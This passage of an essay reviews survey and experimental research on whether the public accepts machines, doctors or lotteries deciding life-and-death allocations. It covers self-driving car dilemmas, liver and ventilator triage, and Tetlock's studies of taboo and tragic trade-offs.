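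Some experts disliked the idea of every car making the same choice, and one thought it was good that different drivers would decide differently. Milford and colleagues doubt that a trained ethicist would accept the natural variation in human decisions as a guide to what is right. It also seems odd to want some drivers to make worse choices for the sake of variety.

The worry makes more sense for a ranking. If fifty hospitals each use their own judgement, a patient whom one hospital underrates may do better at another, but if a single system ranks everyone, a patient it underrates is underrated at every hospital. The faulty predictions in the UK's liver score affected cancer patients across the country. This is a reason to avoid relying on one unreliable system, but not to reject a system that applies a fair standard correctly, because fairness then requires treating similar patients alike.

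Six experts were concerned about transparency because they thought it would be hard to find out why a car had made its choice, or which person was behind it. Two experts said they would prefer a machine to a human driver if they could know how it would act or understand how it had reached its decision.

Other experts preferred the machine for different reasons. One said that a driver's split-second reaction is a reflex, not a decision. Another thought that some bereaved families might find a death easier to accept if there was no person to blame, which recalls the slight leniency that Feier and colleagues found towards people whose algorithm had failed. A third pointed out that a company can change how all its cars behave overnight, while retraining the drivers in one area could take 40 years. But one expert worried that because a car follows a plan somebody made in advance, the death it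 causes involves something like intent, whereas a panicking driver may not have intended anything.

The argument about reflexes hardly applies to a hospital. The interviews show that people who understand the technology raise many of the same objections as people who don't, but they can't show how common these views are, even among engineers.

### Familiarity

In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) tried to find out what kind of person objects to machines making decisions. They asked almost 300 people whether humans or computers should make 18 types of decision, including criminal sentences, the distance a vehicle keeps from the one in front, and which advertisements consumers see. They also measured some participants' politics, empathy, impulsiveness, willingness to take risks and other traits. Neither these traits nor age consistently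 predicted who would prefer computers.

People were more willing to let computers decide if they thought computers were good at complicated tasks, and also if they had heard of computers making that type of decision. The second finding might mean that familiarity makes people more accepting, or that people who like computers read more about them.

Kramer and colleagues chose to study a decision that few participants knew much about: which patients to include in each round of a kidney exchange. Participants were on average undecided about whether a human or a computer should make this decision. After they read a short article about kidney exchanges, their preferences moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Even an article that said only that either humans or computers could do the job had an effect. But everyone read an article of some kind, so some participants may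 have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

In a later experiment with 154 people, participants moved 0.78 points towards computers when they imagined learning from a trusted authority that computers already did this work. When the authority added that there was not enough data to say whether computers did it better, they moved 0.29 points towards humans. They seem to have assumed that nobody would use the computers unless they worked well, and to have changed their minds when they had reason to doubt this.

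These findings suggest that much of the aversion could fade as people get used to machines, and people have had far more contact with AI since 2018. But the experiment also shows that acceptance can grow without good evidence, so a hospital could win people over just by telling them that other hospitals already use its system.

### Livers and money

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) found much more support for machines in a decision close to the case. Of 172 people surveyed in the UK, 69.2 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI in allocating livers, and 72.7 per cent disagreed that this would make them less likely to donate their own organs. Sarah Meredith had not known that a formula already ranked most patients on the UK's waiting list, and the respondents may not have known either.

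Most respondents thought AI would be more consistent than humans (89 per cent) and less biased (82 per cent). But 73.3 per cent thought it less likely to consider the details of individual situations, and 61.6 per cent thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Fear of dehumanisation predicted people's overall opinion better than any other concern, while beliefs about consistency didn't predict it. People may agree that machines are consistent without seeing this as a reason to use them.

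The survey also asked people to divide 100 points among five qualities in a decider. Accuracy received the most, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. Empathy's low ranking is evidence against the idea that people reject machines because machines can't feel. Interpretability's low ranking suggests that opacity worries the public less than it worries some of the engineers. If people mainly want accuracy and impartiality, the system in the case offers them what they want, and a proof would be useful mostly as evidence that it has those qualities.

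The results may differ from Bigman and Gray's partly because Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues deliberately did not ask people to compare AI with a human, which they admit may have produced more favourable answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of Bigman and Gray's participants also rated only one decider, and HealthComp still scored below the midpoint of the scale when Jason recovered.

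A more important difference between the questions is that HealthComp made its decision alone, while "using AI in liver allocation" could mean that a committee looks at an AI's predictions before deciding. Liver allocation also already uses scores and waiting lists, so people may think it suits a computer. Deciding without a child's parents whether to risk his life seems more personal, and even Dr Jones scored below the midpoint when Jason died.

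Still, 10.5 per cent of respondents in the liver survey agreed that they would be less likely to donate. If all of them refused, a more accurate system might have fewer livers to allocate, and patients could die as a result. The researchers point out that some of these people might not have donated anyway.

People seem even more willing to choose a machine when only money is involved. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), people chose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute earnings, and more than 60 per cent chose the algorithm. Fear of human bias did not explain this preference. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* explains that the decider divided two players' earnings from three tasks. It also reports that people were happier when humans decided, even though most had chosen the algorithm.

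So people can prefer a machine before a decision is made and a human afterward. Similarly, in the case of Jason's operation, most people chose the more successful machine in a direct comparison but did not find it more acceptable when they judged it alone. People might therefore be less satisfied with a ranking system once it starts ranking them than a vote to adopt it would suggest.

One advantage of the earnings experiment over the others is that its participants were deciding who would divide their own money, while those who read about Jason were judging a stranger's fate in a story. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might be more or less averse to machines if the outcome affected them personally, but it would be wrong to test this by putting participants' lives at risk.

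### Machines as advisers

People are much more positive about machines that only advise. Bigman and Gray gave another 100 people three options for Jason's operation. Only 4 wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted Dr Jones to decide alone, and 64 wanted Dr Jones to decide after receiving HealthComp's recommendation. So 96 wanted the doctor to have the final say, but 68 wanted the machine involved.

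Interviews about kidney allocation had similar results. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 Americans whether AI could help medical professionals decide who gets a kidney. Thirteen thought it might be useful, and 17 wanted caution and considerable human oversight. The question was about helping, so it probably encouraged people to think of AI as an assistant.

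Some participants thought the machine's lack of emotion would make it fairer. A few distrusted their own judgement, for instance because being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped a machine would be more objective. One said that following a computer would spare people guilt, as long as they knew it weighed the criteria fairly. But another thought a machine with no sense of the value of a life would be the most frightening thing of all.

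Another participant worried that AI would not think the way they did, and so might rank patients differently. Keswani and colleagues argue that people may need to see a machine reason in a familiar way before they trust its moral judgements. But their interviews also showed that people reason about patients in very different ways, so neither a machine nor a doctor could think like all of them.

Patients seem to want similar limits. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, describes British studies in which transplant recipients were generally open to AI but wary of letting it work unsupervised on high-stakes tasks, and wanted doctors to remain clearly responsible. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, a study of consultations before surgery, patients preferred a doctor with less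 accurate information to an AI working alone with better information. This shows that people may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for human contact, though the study didn't involve decisions about who lives.

It is less clear that the power to override a machine makes people more willing to use it. In the liver survey, 87.2 per cent agreed that a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI. But Kramer and colleagues told some participants that humans could override the computers and others that humans couldn't, and this made no significant difference to who participants wanted to decide in any of the three surveys, even after reminders were added.

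One explanation is that respondents could agree to an override without accepting any downside. Nobody told them that a doctor who overrules a very accurate machine will usually make its decisions worse. They might have answered differently if asked how many additional deaths they would accept in return for a human veto. Another explanation is that people don't regard a veto as real control. A machine that decides unless someone stops it still makes the decision, whereas Dr Jones decides for himself after hearing HealthComp's advice.

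### Whether anyone has tested a proof of fairness

Most of these findings concern life and death, but none of the experiments gave people a proof that a machine's ranking was fair. The closest was HealthComp's 95 per cent success rate, which is evidence of accuracy, but an accurate system could still rank people by an unfair standard. The engineers said they would accept a machine they could follow, and the participant said they would trust a computer that weighed the criteria fairly. Both conditions are nearer to a proof, but these were predictions about their own reactions, which may be wrong.

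A direct test would need to separate several possible objections. All participants could read that Ben lost the ventilator to Carla, but some would read that a doctor had chosen, some a machine, and some a lottery. Within each group, half would also learn that independent experts had checked that the decider followed the hospital's standard. If the check raised approval of the machine's decision more than the doctor's, people had probably doubted that the machine would follow the standard. If it raised approval of neither, they might object to the standard itself or to ranking patients at all. If people who accepted both the standard and the check still preferred the doctor, they would be objecting to the machine itself.

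The lottery matters because someone may prefer a doctor to a machine but prefer drawing lots to both. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) used a wider comparison of this kind to study how American parents think schools should allocate scarce help. They compared a predictive algorithm, administrative rules, a lottery, petitions from those who wanted the help, and professional judgement. The same options would make sense for allocating ventilators.

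Even this experiment would not quite test the proof in the case. Most participants could not follow a long formal proof, so their answers would partly depend on whether they trusted the experts who vouched for it, as real patients' answers would.

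## By what standard, if any, people want lives ranked

Someone who objects when Carla gets the ventilator instead of Ben may think the hospital chose the wrong standard, or that nobody should rank patients at all. In either case, they would object just as much if a doctor had done the ranking. Researchers have asked very large numbers of people whom they would save, first in imaginary car crashes and later in imaginary hospitals. The answers vary with the wording of the question, and especially with whether people can answer that everyone should count equally.

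### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers launched the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one scenario, two elderly men and an elderly woman are crossing the road against the signal. If the car stays on course, it will kill them. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor must choose which of the two outcomes they prefer. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on nearly 40 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories.

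The scenarios differ along nine dimensions. The car may have to choose between humans and pets, passengers and pedestrians, more people and fewer, women and men, young and old, fit and unfit, people of high and low social status, or pedestrians crossing legally and those crossing illegally. The ninth dimension is whether the car stays on course or swerves. Visitors see 13 scenarios in a session. Most scenarios vary several dimensions at once, so no single choice shows which difference mattered to the visitor.

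Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis to separate the dimensions. When they measured one, the others averaged out over millions of choices because the website varies them at random. For age, the researchers took the share of cases in which people spared the younger characters, subtracted the share in which they spared the older ones, and got 0.49. One group always dies, so the two shares add up to 1, and people therefore spared the young roughly 75 per cent of the time and the old 25 per cent.

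People most strongly favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians crossing legally. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people were weaker but still clear. Compared with an ordinary adult, babies were the most favoured single characters, and criminals were less favoured than dogs.

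Whether the car had to swerve mattered little to people. This is consistent with the common view that a surgeon must not kill one visitor to save five patients, because the car will kill someone whichever way it goes, while a surgeon who leaves the visitor alone kills nobody.

The results varied between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American countries. In countries with more economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more strongly. Differences between individuals were smaller. Both men and women favoured women, for instance, but men did so slightly less.

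Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat these results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. Visitors chose to take part, and they were probably more interested in technology than most people. The scenarios also presented everyone's age and fate as certain, which is unrealistic for cars but closer to the thought experiment, in which the system knows both.

A German government commission had already taken a different view of age in its 2017 ethics code for automated driving, the first official guidance on these choices. Guideline 7 puts human life ahead of animal life, which fits the strong preference of the website's users for sparing humans. Guideline 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. Awad and colleagues think a government with such a rule would have to explain it and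 should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children, though they don't claim that Germany should change its code to match public opinion.

### Letting people choose equality

If a survey asks only whether a car should kill men or women, someone who thinks sex shouldn't matter can't say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine website had this defect. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how manufacturers should program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each of eight dimensions. About half the participants had to favour one group or the other, as on the website, and their answers closely matched its results. The rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

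Adding the option to treat people equally changed the results. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when they could choose equality, 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equality was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The equal option may have attracted people simply because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study, with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But 53.1 per cent now wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

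In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9 per cent) chose the first car. But the second car combined several personal features, so someone who wanted to save children first but thought it outrageous to favour the rich would have had to reject it.

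Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The choices might have revealed a racial bias, but it would be absurd to conclude that people want racist cars, because they may not want anyone to act on that bias. Their argument applies equally to gender and class.

### The reply, and what both sides accept

In a reply published with the criticism, Awad and colleagues point out that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it on the website too. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. They also think the wording of the first study favoured equality. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, in which case fewer people would probably have chosen it. When Bigman and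 Gray changed the wording for their second study, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

The reply also presents new data from a page that visitors to the website could open after their 13 choices. The page had a slider for each dimension, such as one running from a baby to an elderly person. Setting a slider to the middle meant that the difference should not matter. Each slider started where the visitor's choices suggested it should be, and more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page moved at least one.

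The final positions for 585,531 people confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for younger lives and for pedestrians who cross legally. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the middle, which fits the weak preferences in the original results. The only clear gap was on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but wanted to treat everyone the same when asked directly. Awad and colleagues accept that these people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

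The sliders are good evidence that many people want to save the young first. They didn't use the word "kill", and they let people choose equality. But the visitors had just chosen victims in 13 scenarios, and anyone who thought age irrelevant may have had to move a slider that started near the baby. Bigman and Gray's main samples were also much closer to a cross-section of their two countries.

Both sides accept that people want cars to save more lives when they can, and that most people, when asked directly, do not want gender, fitness or social status to count. They also agree that the method affects the answers and that researchers should use more than one. They mainly disagree about age. Obeying the law seems to matter to many people with either method, at least when the option to treat people equally mentions killing.

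If a car that ignores age and gender must hit one of two people and stays on course, it hits whoever happens to be in front of it, much like a lottery. A hospital that ignored everything about its patients would have to draw lots or treat whoever arrived first. Surveys about ventilators have found little support for drawing lots, although people who want cars to treat everyone equally might be expected to want the same from hospitals.

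### Ranking patients or refusing to

Several of the researchers behind the Moral Machine later studied triage. *Polarized Citizen Preferences for the Ethical Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* (Awad, Bago and colleagues, 2022) surveyed representative samples of 1,000 people in each of Brazil, France, Japan and the United States, and 7,599 visitors to the Moral Machine website from 20 countries. Participants read about a ventilator shortage and rated, from 0 to 100, how much hospitals should consider each of five criteria: the chance of recovery, age, quality of life after the illness, past help in fighting the virus, and likely future help. They also rated first come, first served and a random lottery, which ignore all five criteria.

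The researchers counted people as accepting a criterion if they rated it above both of these methods. In all four representative samples, the largest group, between 23 and 35 per cent, accepted none of the criteria. The second largest group, between 12 and 23 per cent, accepted all five. These were also the two largest groups in each of the 20 countries on the website. Politics did not consistently explain the division, since conservatives in the United States were more likely to reject every criterion, while those in France were less likely to.

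So a substantial minority seem to object to ranking patients, whoever does it, though the researchers' way of counting may exaggerate how many. Someone who gives first come, first served 70 points and chance of recovery 65 counts as rejecting chance of recovery, although they want hospitals to consider it and might be content with a mixture. In France and Japan, even people counted as rejecting chance of recovery rated it above the midpoint on average. It was the least divisive criterion overall, while priority for health workers had little support.

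The people who rejected every criterion mostly wanted first come, first served, which averaged between 50 and 66 points in the four representative samples. The lottery averaged only between 13 and 19. Ethicists tend to prefer the lottery, but the public may feel that arriving first, unlike winning a draw, gives someone a claim to treatment.

### Attitudes to lotteries

*Lottery or Triage?* reports a larger experiment, run between November 2020 and May 2021, in which 15,380 people in 14 countries read about a plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines among nurses. Half read that a lottery would decide, and half that a committee of expert physicians would set priorities. They rated how appropriate the plan was from 0 to 100. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61, and the committee scored higher in every country. The lottery's average rating ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. Men,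 people with higher incomes, people with less education and people on the political right rated the lottery higher than others did.

This doesn't necessarily mean people wanted the nurses ranked by any particular standard. They may just have trusted doctors to find a good one, and might have changed their minds if they had learned, for instance, that the committee put younger nurses first.

In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) let people decide case by case whether to use a lottery. In August 2023, 1,998 people in Europe and North America imagined serving on an ethics committee that had one ventilator for two patients. Each participant saw ten pairs of patients, who could differ in chance of survival, age, weight, disability, vaccination, volunteer work, whether they had children, and whether they were already on a ventilator. Participants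 had to choose a patient in the first five pairs but could leave the choice to chance in the other five.

Participants chose a lottery for only 20.3 per cent of the pairs, but 61.6 per cent chose one at least once. Most people thought a lottery suitable for some patients but not as a general rule. This is compatible with the very high support for equality in Bigman and Gray's studies, where participants considered one difference at a time, usually one like gender that doesn't affect how much good a rescue would do. Keßler and Krumpal's patients often differed in their chance of survival, and someone who thinks gender is irrelevant can still think a better chance of survival is a reason to choose one patient over another.

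The wording may also make lotteries look worse than the versions ethicists recommend. Keßler and Krumpal, like Awad and colleagues, described a lottery that ignores all individual characteristics, while ethicists usually recommend a lottery only among patients with similar prognoses.

People may find unequal odds more acceptable than equal ones. Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025), in *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, surveyed 301 people over three years about allocating medical resources between two patients of different ages. Seventeen per cent favoured equal probabilities, 63 per cent gave priority to the younger patient and 20 per cent to the older. The researchers interpret this as strong support for weighted lotteries of the kind Broome suggests. But these percentages don't show how many people would prefer such a lottery to simply treating the younger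 patient.

### Survival, sickness and place in the queue

Surveys that ask people to judge each standard separately find more agreement. *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Buckwalter and Peterson, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,868 Americans in April and May 2020. In the first, each participant read about one hospital's policy and rated, from 1 to 7, whether it was a good policy and whether they would choose that hospital for themselves or a loved one. Keßler and Krumpal's participants rated the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

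| Who gets priority | United States, 2020, when resources are scarce (midpoint 4) | Europe and North America, 2023 (midpoint 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best chance of survival | 4.59 | 5.0 |
| Sickest | 5.10 | 4.2 |
| Youngest | not asked | 4.4 |
| First to arrive | 3.50 | 3.3 |
| Most useful to others in future | 2.23 | 3.7 |
| Winner of a lottery | not asked | 2.4 |

In both surveys, people approved of giving priority to the patients most likely to survive, and also to the sickest. A hospital often cannot do both, because the sickest patients tend to have the worst chances. When Buckwalter and Peterson repeated their question with new participants, the two policies scored almost the same, 4.70 for the sickest and 4.58 for the best chances. People who rate policies one at a time can overlook the conflict. Keßler and Krumpal's participants had to choose between patients, and they favoured those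 with a better chance of survival. Other things being equal, a patient with an 80 per cent chance was about 30 percentage points more likely to get the ventilator than one with a 20 per cent chance.

The figures for usefulness also depend on the wording. The American hospital gave priority to those who stood "to contribute the most to society", while the later survey gave the example of parents raising children. Many people might favor parents to spare the children from losing a parent, even though few would call a parent more important than a childless patient.

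Attitudes to the queue changed when saving one patient meant taking treatment away from another. In Buckwalter and Peterson's second experiment, some participants read about policies for moving life-saving resources between existing patients. Support for putting the best chances first fell from 4.58 to 3.86, and support for putting the sickest first fell from 4.70 to 4.05. A policy of letting patients keep resources until they recovered or died scored 4.54 and was the only one of the four policies to score significantly above the midpoint. Buckwalter and Peterson suggest that people may see forcibly withdrawing treatment as close to killing.

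Yet whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference to the choices of Keßler and Krumpal's participants. It appeared as one of eight facts in a list, and they had only to say who should be ventilated. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants read that the hospital would take resources from one patient and give them to another. Germany's former ban on *ex-post* triage would therefore seem pointless from the first survey but popular from the second. Buckwalter and Peterson's wording better describes what the doctor would have to do.

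### When saving more lives disadvantages a group

In their third experiment, Buckwalter and Peterson told participants that a hospital was prioritizing patients with the best chances of recovery, and had discovered that this disadvantaged a group whose members were less likely to recover. The hospital either kept the policy, which would save more people, or gave the group the same priority as everyone else, which would save more of the group but fewer people overall.

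When the group was people of colour, keeping the policy scored 3.90 and changing it scored 4.91. For people with disabilities, the scores were 4.20 and 4.66, which was not a statistically significant difference. The hospital's decision made little difference to the score when the group was elderly people (4.48 and 4.68). For people with addictions, keeping the policy scored slightly higher than changing it (4.74 and 4.39), but this difference wasn't significant either.

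People were thus more willing to accept the same loss of life for the sake of equality for some groups than for others. Buckwalter and Peterson think people may want to redress injustice, since unjust living conditions often cause the illnesses that make people of colour less likely to survive. The patients whose clinics closed in the earlier example made a similar complaint. The results for addiction are harder to defend on these grounds, because poverty and bad treatment contribute to addiction too. People may have blamed patients with addictions for their illness, as Harris did with smokers in his lottery.

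Support for saving the most lives may also depend on whether people expect to lose by it. Buckwalter and Peterson cite earlier research in Maryland, where 83 per cent of participants in Howard County thought this standard was always or often acceptable. Only 33 per cent agreed in East Baltimore, which has many traditionally Black communities. A Baltimore hospital that relied on a national average could therefore adopt a standard that most of its patients reject.

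### Lives, life-years and jobs

People who agree that age should matter may disagree about how much. Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years*, studied this in 12 countries during the pandemic. More than 14,000 people took part, according to *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, an article by the researchers on the website of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Participants chose between giving a life-saving vaccine to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left to live and giving it to one or more 75-year-olds with about 10 years each. The researchers varied the number of 75-year-olds to estimate how many older lives people would give up to save the younger person.

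Someone who wanted to maximise life-years would give up as many as three 75-year-olds with 10 years left each to save one 55-year-old with 30. Someone who counted every life equally would never give up more than one. The average across countries was about two and a half, which is closer to maximising life-years than to counting lives, but that average could also come from a mix of people who each follow one rule strictly. About a third of participants did not favour the 55-year-old even over a single 75-year-old.

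The experiment also varied whether the people needing the vaccine had jobs. If both or neither worked, participants would give up just over two 75-year-olds to save one 55-year-old. If only the younger person worked, they would give up more than three. If only the older person worked, many preferred to save the older person. These figures imply that if the 55-year-old lost her job and the 75-year-olds were all retired, participants would give up only about two of them to save her, even though she could still expect to live 30 more years.

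That is ranking by social worth, which people strongly rejected when Buckwalter and Peterson described it as a hospital's policy. Keßler and Krumpal found something similar on a smaller scale. Having children raised a patient's chance of getting the ventilator by about 9 percentage points and volunteer work raised it by about 4, although experts mostly say such things should not count. Visitors to the Moral Machine likewise favoured executives when they chose in the scenarios, but favoured equality when they set the sliders. A system would include social worth if it learned its standard from people's choices between patients, but would probably leave it out if it learned from the policies they endorse.

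People's views can also change with a little reflection. Buckwalter and Peterson describe research by Huang and colleagues on a ventilator that could go to a 25-year-old or to a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Participants were about evenly divided on whether it was acceptable for doctors to give it to the younger patient. More of them found it acceptable if the researchers had first encouraged them to reason as though they did not know which patient they would be. This exercise removes one source of bias, but it directs attention to what each patient stands to gain. Asking participants to imagine how the older patient would feel about losing her place might have moved them the other way.

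## Whether public objection counts against the machine

A hospital may have reason to listen to people's objections to the system even if a few minutes' reflection can change their minds about who should get a ventilator. They may have noticed something wrong with the system, in which case their objection is evidence of a fault. They may also be refusing to let the system decide about them, and a refusal can matter even when the reason for it is bad. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, for example, even if the patient's reason is trivial.

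### Which objections the thought experiment answers

| Objection | What would answer it | Does the case supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will make mistakes | Correct facts and a sound proof | Yes, for anyone who believes the proof |
| The machine will be biased | A fair standard, correctly applied | Yes, for anyone who believes the proof and accepts the standard |
| Nobody can tell why it chose | An explanation people can follow | Only if they can follow the proof |
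| Nobody should rank lives | A way of choosing without ranking | No |
| Somebody should answer for the choice | People who take responsibility | No |
| Whoever controls the system has too much power | Limits on what they can do with it | No |

Most people would have to take an expert's word for the proof, which is a lot to ask. Opacity is even harder to remove. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, point out that a computer could learn to predict which choices people will call wrong without being able to give a recognisable reason. They think people deserve to know why an AI decided against them. Ben would still lack that explanation if only another computer could read the proof.

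The last three objections in the table aren't about whether the ranking is correct, so proving it correct can't answer them. The hospital could do more to address them by naming the people responsible for the system and letting the public replace them, but anyone who thinks nobody should rank lives would still object.

Research on another unpopular proposal suggests how many people might still object if the hospital answered their stated objections. The blog post *Tetlock and Taboo* summarises work in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people about markets in organs and adoption. About 90 per cent opposed them. Their main complaints were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that poor people would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. When Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and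 that every other method had failed, 60 per cent were still opposed.

So some people seem to have meant what they said, and changed their minds when the problem went away. The rest may have had a reason they hadn't mentioned, doubted that the vouchers would work, or had no reason at all.

### The debunking argument

Someone who suspects that there is no reason could argue as follows.

1. People object to the machine because it is unfamiliar, because they prefer harm that comes from doing nothing, or because they refuse to trade one life against another.
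2. These causes would make them object whether or not the machine's choice was wrong.
3. So their objection is no evidence that the choice is wrong.

Showing that an objection has a psychological cause doesn't discredit it, because every belief has such a cause. Disgust, for example, makes people refuse rotten meat, which really is dangerous. The argument therefore depends on its second step, which is more plausible for some causes than for others.

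The case for discounting public objection is most plausible when the objection comes from unfamiliarity. In research by Kramer and colleagues, people warmed to computers when they imagined learning that computers already did the job, although already doing a job is weak evidence of doing it well. But the machine's defenders face the same problem. If people come to accept the system only because they have got used to it, their approval is no better as evidence than their earlier objection was.

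A preference for harm by omission is harder to dismiss. Psychologists have found that people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, which they call omission bias. Calling it a bias assumes that the difference doesn't matter morally, which is what Harris and his critics disagree about. Experiments can show that people draw this distinction, but not that they are wrong to draw it. This preference can't explain why people would rather have a doctor rank Ana, Ben and Carla than a machine, since the doctor acts too. It might explain why a hospital's patients would rather keep the present arrangement, even if more of them die under it, than vote for a new one.

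### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Researchers have studied the refusal to trade lives the most. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* is between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as a life and money, while a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values, such as one life and another.

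In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the tragic version, Robert had to give the only liver to either Johnny or an equally sick six-year-old boy. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny or on equipment and salaries. Some participants read that Robert decided easily and quickly, while others read that he found the decision very difficult and thought for a long time. The researchers also varied what he decided. They used participants' answers to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

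| | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| Johnny's life or $1,000,000 | 3.23 | 4.48 |

When Robert had to choose between the boys, people's reactions hardly depended on which one he saved, but they were angrier if he decided quickly. When he had to choose between Johnny's life and money, they were angrier if he took his time. They judged him most harshly (5.71) when he thought hard and then kept the money, and least harshly (1.51) when he saved Johnny at once. Even when he saved Johnny, long thought made his score nearly two points worse. Tetlock and colleagues explain that in a tragic choice, between two lives, long thought shows respect for what is at stake. In a taboo choice, between a life and money, it suggests that he might have been willing to trade the life.

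Choosing between Ana, Ben and Carla is a tragic trade-off, so people may not find it unthinkable. But the machine would rank them in an instant, much like the Robert who finds the choice easy. This comparison is a guess, because the experiment involved only a human Robert. If it is right, the debunking argument works well here. A man who picks between two dying children without hesitating probably hasn't read their files or doesn't care much. An all-knowing system could consider everything in a second, so its speed would not be a sign of carelessness. Making the system wait an hour before announcing its choice might win the hospital more approval, but it wouldn't improve the choice, and the patients might die in the meantime.

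A ranking can also look like a taboo trade-off, especially if the hospital scores every patient and presents the scores alongside a budget. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often go along with taboo trade-offs when somebody redescribes them as routine or tragic. Public anger could therefore depend on how the hospital words its announcement, even though the wording would not change who lives.

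What counts as taboo also varies with politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things such as body parts, votes and adoption rights. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians were hardly bothered. There were only 12 libertarians, and disagreement does not show that a question has no right answer. Still, people whose outrage depends on their politics have some reason to check whether it is justified.

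One explanation of these reactions is that people find the comparison strange or difficult. According to *What's bad is easy*, taboos typically arise when someone asks people to express a value such as freedom in an unfamiliar measure such as dollars. Tetlock and colleagues think difficulty is only part of the explanation, since people compare apples with oranges in the supermarket without shame. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observe that people find it offensive even to be asked to put a price on their children.

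People may be right to refuse some comparisons. A mother who works out how much money she would want for her child has failed as a mother, even if nobody could pay her figure. Some commitments consist partly in refusing to make certain comparisons. Tetlock and colleagues take this idea from Raz and others, and sum it up as "To compare is to destroy." On this view, people have a good reason to refuse, even though their refusal also has a psychological cause.

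Ben might want that kind of commitment from his own doctor, and feel uneasy if she were calculating whether he was worth more than Carla. But even a devoted mother has to choose if two of her children are drowning and she has one lifebelt. So refusing to compare patients doesn't remove the need to choose between them. That refusal could support a lottery, or having someone other than Ben's doctor do the comparing. A machine would suit that role quite well, because it would let doctors stay on their own patients' side.

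### Accepting the procedure

If the debunking argument succeeded completely, and every objection came from habit or confusion, the hospital would know that the public had found no fault with the system. But it still might not have the authority to use the system, just as a candidate who loses an election can't take office by proving that she would have governed better than the winner.

Voters who lose an election usually accept the result because they accept the procedure, and patients could do the same. Ben might have agreed, while he was healthy, to a procedure that later gave the ventilator to Carla instead of him, and he doesn't have to agree with that result. It is reasonable to require that people have a fair say in choosing the procedure and can later challenge and change it. Requiring everyone to agree would be too strict, since one objector could then block any method, including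 the one the hospital already uses.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that because the public pays for public hospitals, people have some right to have their values represented there. They add that a hospital that ignores those values may lose the public's support, and that experts are sometimes wrong and can learn from the public.

Raz's account of authority, however, seems to favor the machine, because patients would come closer to meeting the standard by following an all-knowing system than by relying on their doctors. But Raz also allows that in some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example. Triage is a less clear one, because someone who marries badly mostly harms himself, while a community that chooses its patients badly lets other people die.

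### Virtual democracy

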